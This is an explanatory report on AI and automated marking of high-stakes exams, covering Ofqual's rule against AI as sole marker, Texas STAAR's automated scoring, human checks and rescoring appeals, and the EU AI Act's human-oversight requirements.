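Ofqual regulates England's vocational qualifications and school exams, such as GCSEs and A levels. In September 2023 it told all awarding organisations, the bodies that run these exams, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its regulations. In a policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explained that the regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency about how it awards marks.

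The first reason follows from a definition, and only the second depends on evidence. One awarding organisation explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, so AI would fall outside the definition even if it never made a mistake. The policy leaves room for simpler software, because Ofqual does not count a system as AI if human experts set its marking rules and it cannot adapt beyond them.

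Ofqual revised the policy on 16 July 2026, and the policy's summary now mentions efficiency, productivity and growth. Ofqual said its regulatory approach had not changed, according to *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. This implies that the rule on sole markers still stands.

The e-Assessment Association, which represents the assessment industry among others, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that human markers also tire and their standards drift, so nobody should expect AI to be perfect. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and sent low-confidence cases to people. Comparing AI with human marking is reasonable, but the 91% is hard to interpret because the association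 does not give the mark scale or the rate at which two examiners would agree, or say whether the figure includes the cases sent to people.

### Combining AI with examiners

In January 2026 Ofqual published a working paper that considers what would have to be true before AI could take a larger role. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, describes several ways to combine AI with examiners:

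- Examiners mark the scripts, and AI checks their marks or picks out unusual answers.
- AI marks first, and examiners mark all or some of the scripts again.
- AI marks, and experts only monitor statistics such as the distribution of scores.

Ofqual particularly supports work on AI for quality assurance, which fits the first arrangement. Williamson writes that using AI as a sole or primary marker would break the current rules, so the other two appear to be ruled out even though they involve people. In both, oversight is also hard to combine with savings. If examiners re-mark every script, the board saves little or nothing. If they only monitor the statistics, they can notice that marks have become too generous but not that one student has the wrong grade.

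One attraction of LLMs is that a board could use one system for many subjects instead of building one for each. Williamson warns that current AI's performance on new tasks is hard to predict, and that its confidence measures do not necessarily reflect its accuracy. The experiments described earlier, on new topics and on confidence scores, support both warnings.

The paper compares LLMs with older scoring engines, which measure chosen features of an answer and learn from marked examples how to combine them.

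| Property | Feature-based engine | Generative LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully interpret how it produces a mark | Yes | No |
| It relies on features relevant to the quality being marked | Under the designers' control | Unknown without investigation |
| The same answer always gets the same mark | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Its builders can fully specify the training data | Yes | No |
| Its marks are reliable | Needs testing | Needs testing |

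Williamson also asks whether the AI is meant to predict examiners' marks, reproduce them with all their flaws, complement them or improve on them. High agreement with examiners is relevant evidence if the aim is to predict their marks, but it can't show that the AI marks better than they do.

The paper finds no general case that AI marking is valid in high-stakes qualifications. According to the paper, there are principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but the evidence must be specific to the qualification, the candidates, the types of question and the qualities those questions test. This makes a single system for every subject less appealing, because a board would still have to pay examiners to mark samples from each exam.

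### How Texas divides the scoring

Since December 2023, an automated engine has been the first to score short written answers and essays on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the state, the engine is not generative AI. It measures features of writing quality and meaning, and its developers fit it to human scores separately for each question. It is therefore closer to the first column of the table, and its results are weak evidence about the accuracy of LLM judges, but STAAR is still an example of how a large exam system divides work between software and people.

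*Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), from the Texas Education Agency, requires people to score at least 25% of responses in each grade and subject. If a person scores a response, that score is final. People score all responses on the Spanish-language tests.

According to the agency's technical report on the reading tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine scored 9.69 million responses, and people also scored 28.2% of them.

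| Why a person scored the response | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| The engine flagged it as unusual | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| The engine had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

The engine estimates how likely its score is to match the final human score, and the tenth of responses with the lowest estimates go to people. The share in the table is higher because two versions of the engine each flagged responses. Developers fitted the first version to answers from earlier tests, then refitted it during the test period to answers students had just written and rescored everything with the new version.

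This design addresses several problems described in earlier sections. Human scorers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence them. The random sample fairly represents the responses it is drawn from. Refitting the engine to each question and each year's answers avoids relying on a validation from another domain.

Sending the tenth of responses with the lowest confidence to people keeps the workload predictable, but it doesn't limit errors in the rest. On a question that is hard for the engine to score, many scores above the cut-off could also be wrong. According to the technical report, the engine did not perform well on the low-confidence responses, which suggests that the rule does at least select difficult cases.

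### How accurate the engine has to be

The 2023 document says the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. The technical report allows the engine's exact agreement with human scorers to be up to 5.25 percentage points lower than their agreement with one another, and its weighted kappa to be up to 0.10 lower. The engine's average score must be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. Total essay scores have no human-to-human comparison, so their weighted kappa must be at least 0.70.

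All 24 questions met the criteria on the full random sample. Cambium Assessment, which supplies the engine, ran this evaluation itself. It had used part of the random sample to refit the engine, which may slightly inflate agreement on that sample. The report therefore also includes results for responses that were not used in the refit.

Neither test covers the responses that the engine scores zero by rule. According to the 2023 document, responses with special codes, such as those for unusual vocabulary, go to people. But in spring 2024, six of the nine codes led to an automatic zero with no human review. Essays received this zero if they had eight words or fewer, or if they mostly copied the reading passage or the question. Together, the six codes applied to 7% to 16% of essays, depending on the grade, with the highest share in grade 3.

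Most of these zeros are probably correct, since an eight-word essay could hardly earn more. But the engine applied these rules before the random check, and the sample size in each grade is consistent with sampling 10% of only the remaining essays. If the sample did exclude the essays scored by these rules, the check could not measure how often the rules gave a zero to an essay that deserved a point.

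### What Texas appeals show about accuracy

A Texas school district can ask for a person to rescore a STAAR response. KSAT reports in *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune story, that districts made 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of those submitted.

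The share of rescored tests that received higher scores doesn't measure the engine's error rate, because districts choose which tests to submit and look for scores that seem too low. The state also didn't allow a review to lower a score, according to *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), a Dallas Morning News story in the Longview News-Journal. Suppose two equally good readers disagree on 40% of essays, and the second reader's score is higher in half of those cases. Rescoring would then raise 20% of scores even though the second reader was no more accurate.

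A Texas appeals court made a similar point in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), where districts had challenged the use of automated scoring. The court wrote, as quoted by the Longview News-Journal, that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. It ruled against the districts, noting that the state's experts had supported the validity and reliability of the scoring in detail.

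People had given 42% of the scores that were raised in 2026, and the engine had given 58%. Since people score only about a quarter of responses, a human score was about twice as likely to be raised as an engine score. This doesn't prove that the engine is more accurate, because people receive the responses that are difficult for the engine to score, and districts may have submitted human-scored and engine-scored responses at different rates. The random sample is much better evidence, because nobody chose its responses for their scores.

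Appeals can still point to problems that a statewide average hides. In 2025 Dallas submitted about 450 grade 3 tests, and 85% received higher scores, compared with 35% of all its submitted tests. Nearly 40% of the grade 3 scores rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale, which is a lot to attribute to ordinary differences between readers. But 450 selected tests can't show how common such errors were among all grade 3 pupils.

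Texas Public Radio (2026) describes a correction that raised the ratings of nine campuses and five districts. It involved answers that were a number, word or phrase, and the engine had scored none of them.

### Reviewing scores near a boundary

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, so these students no longer have to appeal (Texas Education Agency, 2026). State law will require automatic hand rescoring of some reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

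Such a boundary rule can require a lot of rescoring. KSAT reports in *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) that automatic rescoring affected 23% of the grade 3–8 reading tests in Northside, a San Antonio district.

The rule covers students just below a level but not those who have only just reached it. Suppose 1,000 students are one point short of a pass, another 1,000 have exactly the pass mark, and a second reading would change the result for 15% of each group. Reviewing only the first group would add 150 passes, while reviewing both would leave the total unchanged.

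A state may reasonably prefer errors in a student's favour, but Texas also uses the results to rate schools. Dallas officials estimated that automatic and requested rescores together improved the ratings of five campuses. Two schools with equally good students could therefore receive different ratings if only one looks for scores to challenge.

Access to an appeal also depends on money and staff time. The district pays $50 if the score does not improve, according to *Reporting Events*, the state's guidance for test coordinators. A Dallas principal told the Dallas Morning News that parents at his school, most of them on low incomes, were unlikely to risk that amount. His district took the risk for them, and seven students there went from failing to passing their English tests.

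The state defends the engine mainly on practical grounds. It estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk. Once its rules for such systems take effect, Article 14 will require developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

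Unlike Ofqual's rule, Article 14 doesn't require a person to decide each mark, and unlike the Texas rules, it sets no minimum share for human scoring. A board could therefore have the power to override every mark and seldom use it. The Act also has an exception for some systems that only check work people have already done. Its introduction gives the example of software that looks for departures from a teacher's usual grading pattern, which resembles the quality assurance that Ofqual encourages.

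Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

### Reasons for review that better accuracy would not remove

Several of Ofqual's concerns can be measured. A board could test an LLM judge on a new exam, check whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and compare its errors across groups of students. If the results were good enough, inaccuracy, bias and unpredictability would no longer be strong reasons for human marking.

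Making an LLM judge more accurate doesn't make it accountable for a wrong grade. Someone must have the authority to correct the grade and the duty to explain what happened. This leaves open whether a person has to mark every script. Williamson treats the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability as an open question for regulators.

A rule requiring human involvement is not evidence that review improves the marks. An examiner who sees the AI's mark first and nearly always accepts it may satisfy a rule against marking by AI alone while correcting very little.

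The right to an explanation can mean two things. A student may want to know why the answer deserved its mark, such as which points in the mark scheme it missed. An LLM can write that explanation, and an examiner can check it against the script. The student may instead want to know how the system arrived at the mark. Williamson notes that methods for explaining AI systems can give misleading results, and a judge can be highly accurate even if no one can explain how it reached a mark.

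A student's right to challenge a mark is a reason to offer human review after marking, but not necessarily before it. Texas, for example, lets a machine score first and has people handle every appeal. The right is less useful to students who don't know about it or can't afford to use it.

More accurate AI could worsen the loss of assessment expertise, which Williamson lists as a risk of reducing human marking. As accuracy improves, a board needs fewer examiners for everyday work, but it still needs skilled ones to decide appeals and to mark samples that check whether the AI is still accurate. Texas depends on human scorers for both, and for the scores it uses to refit the engine.
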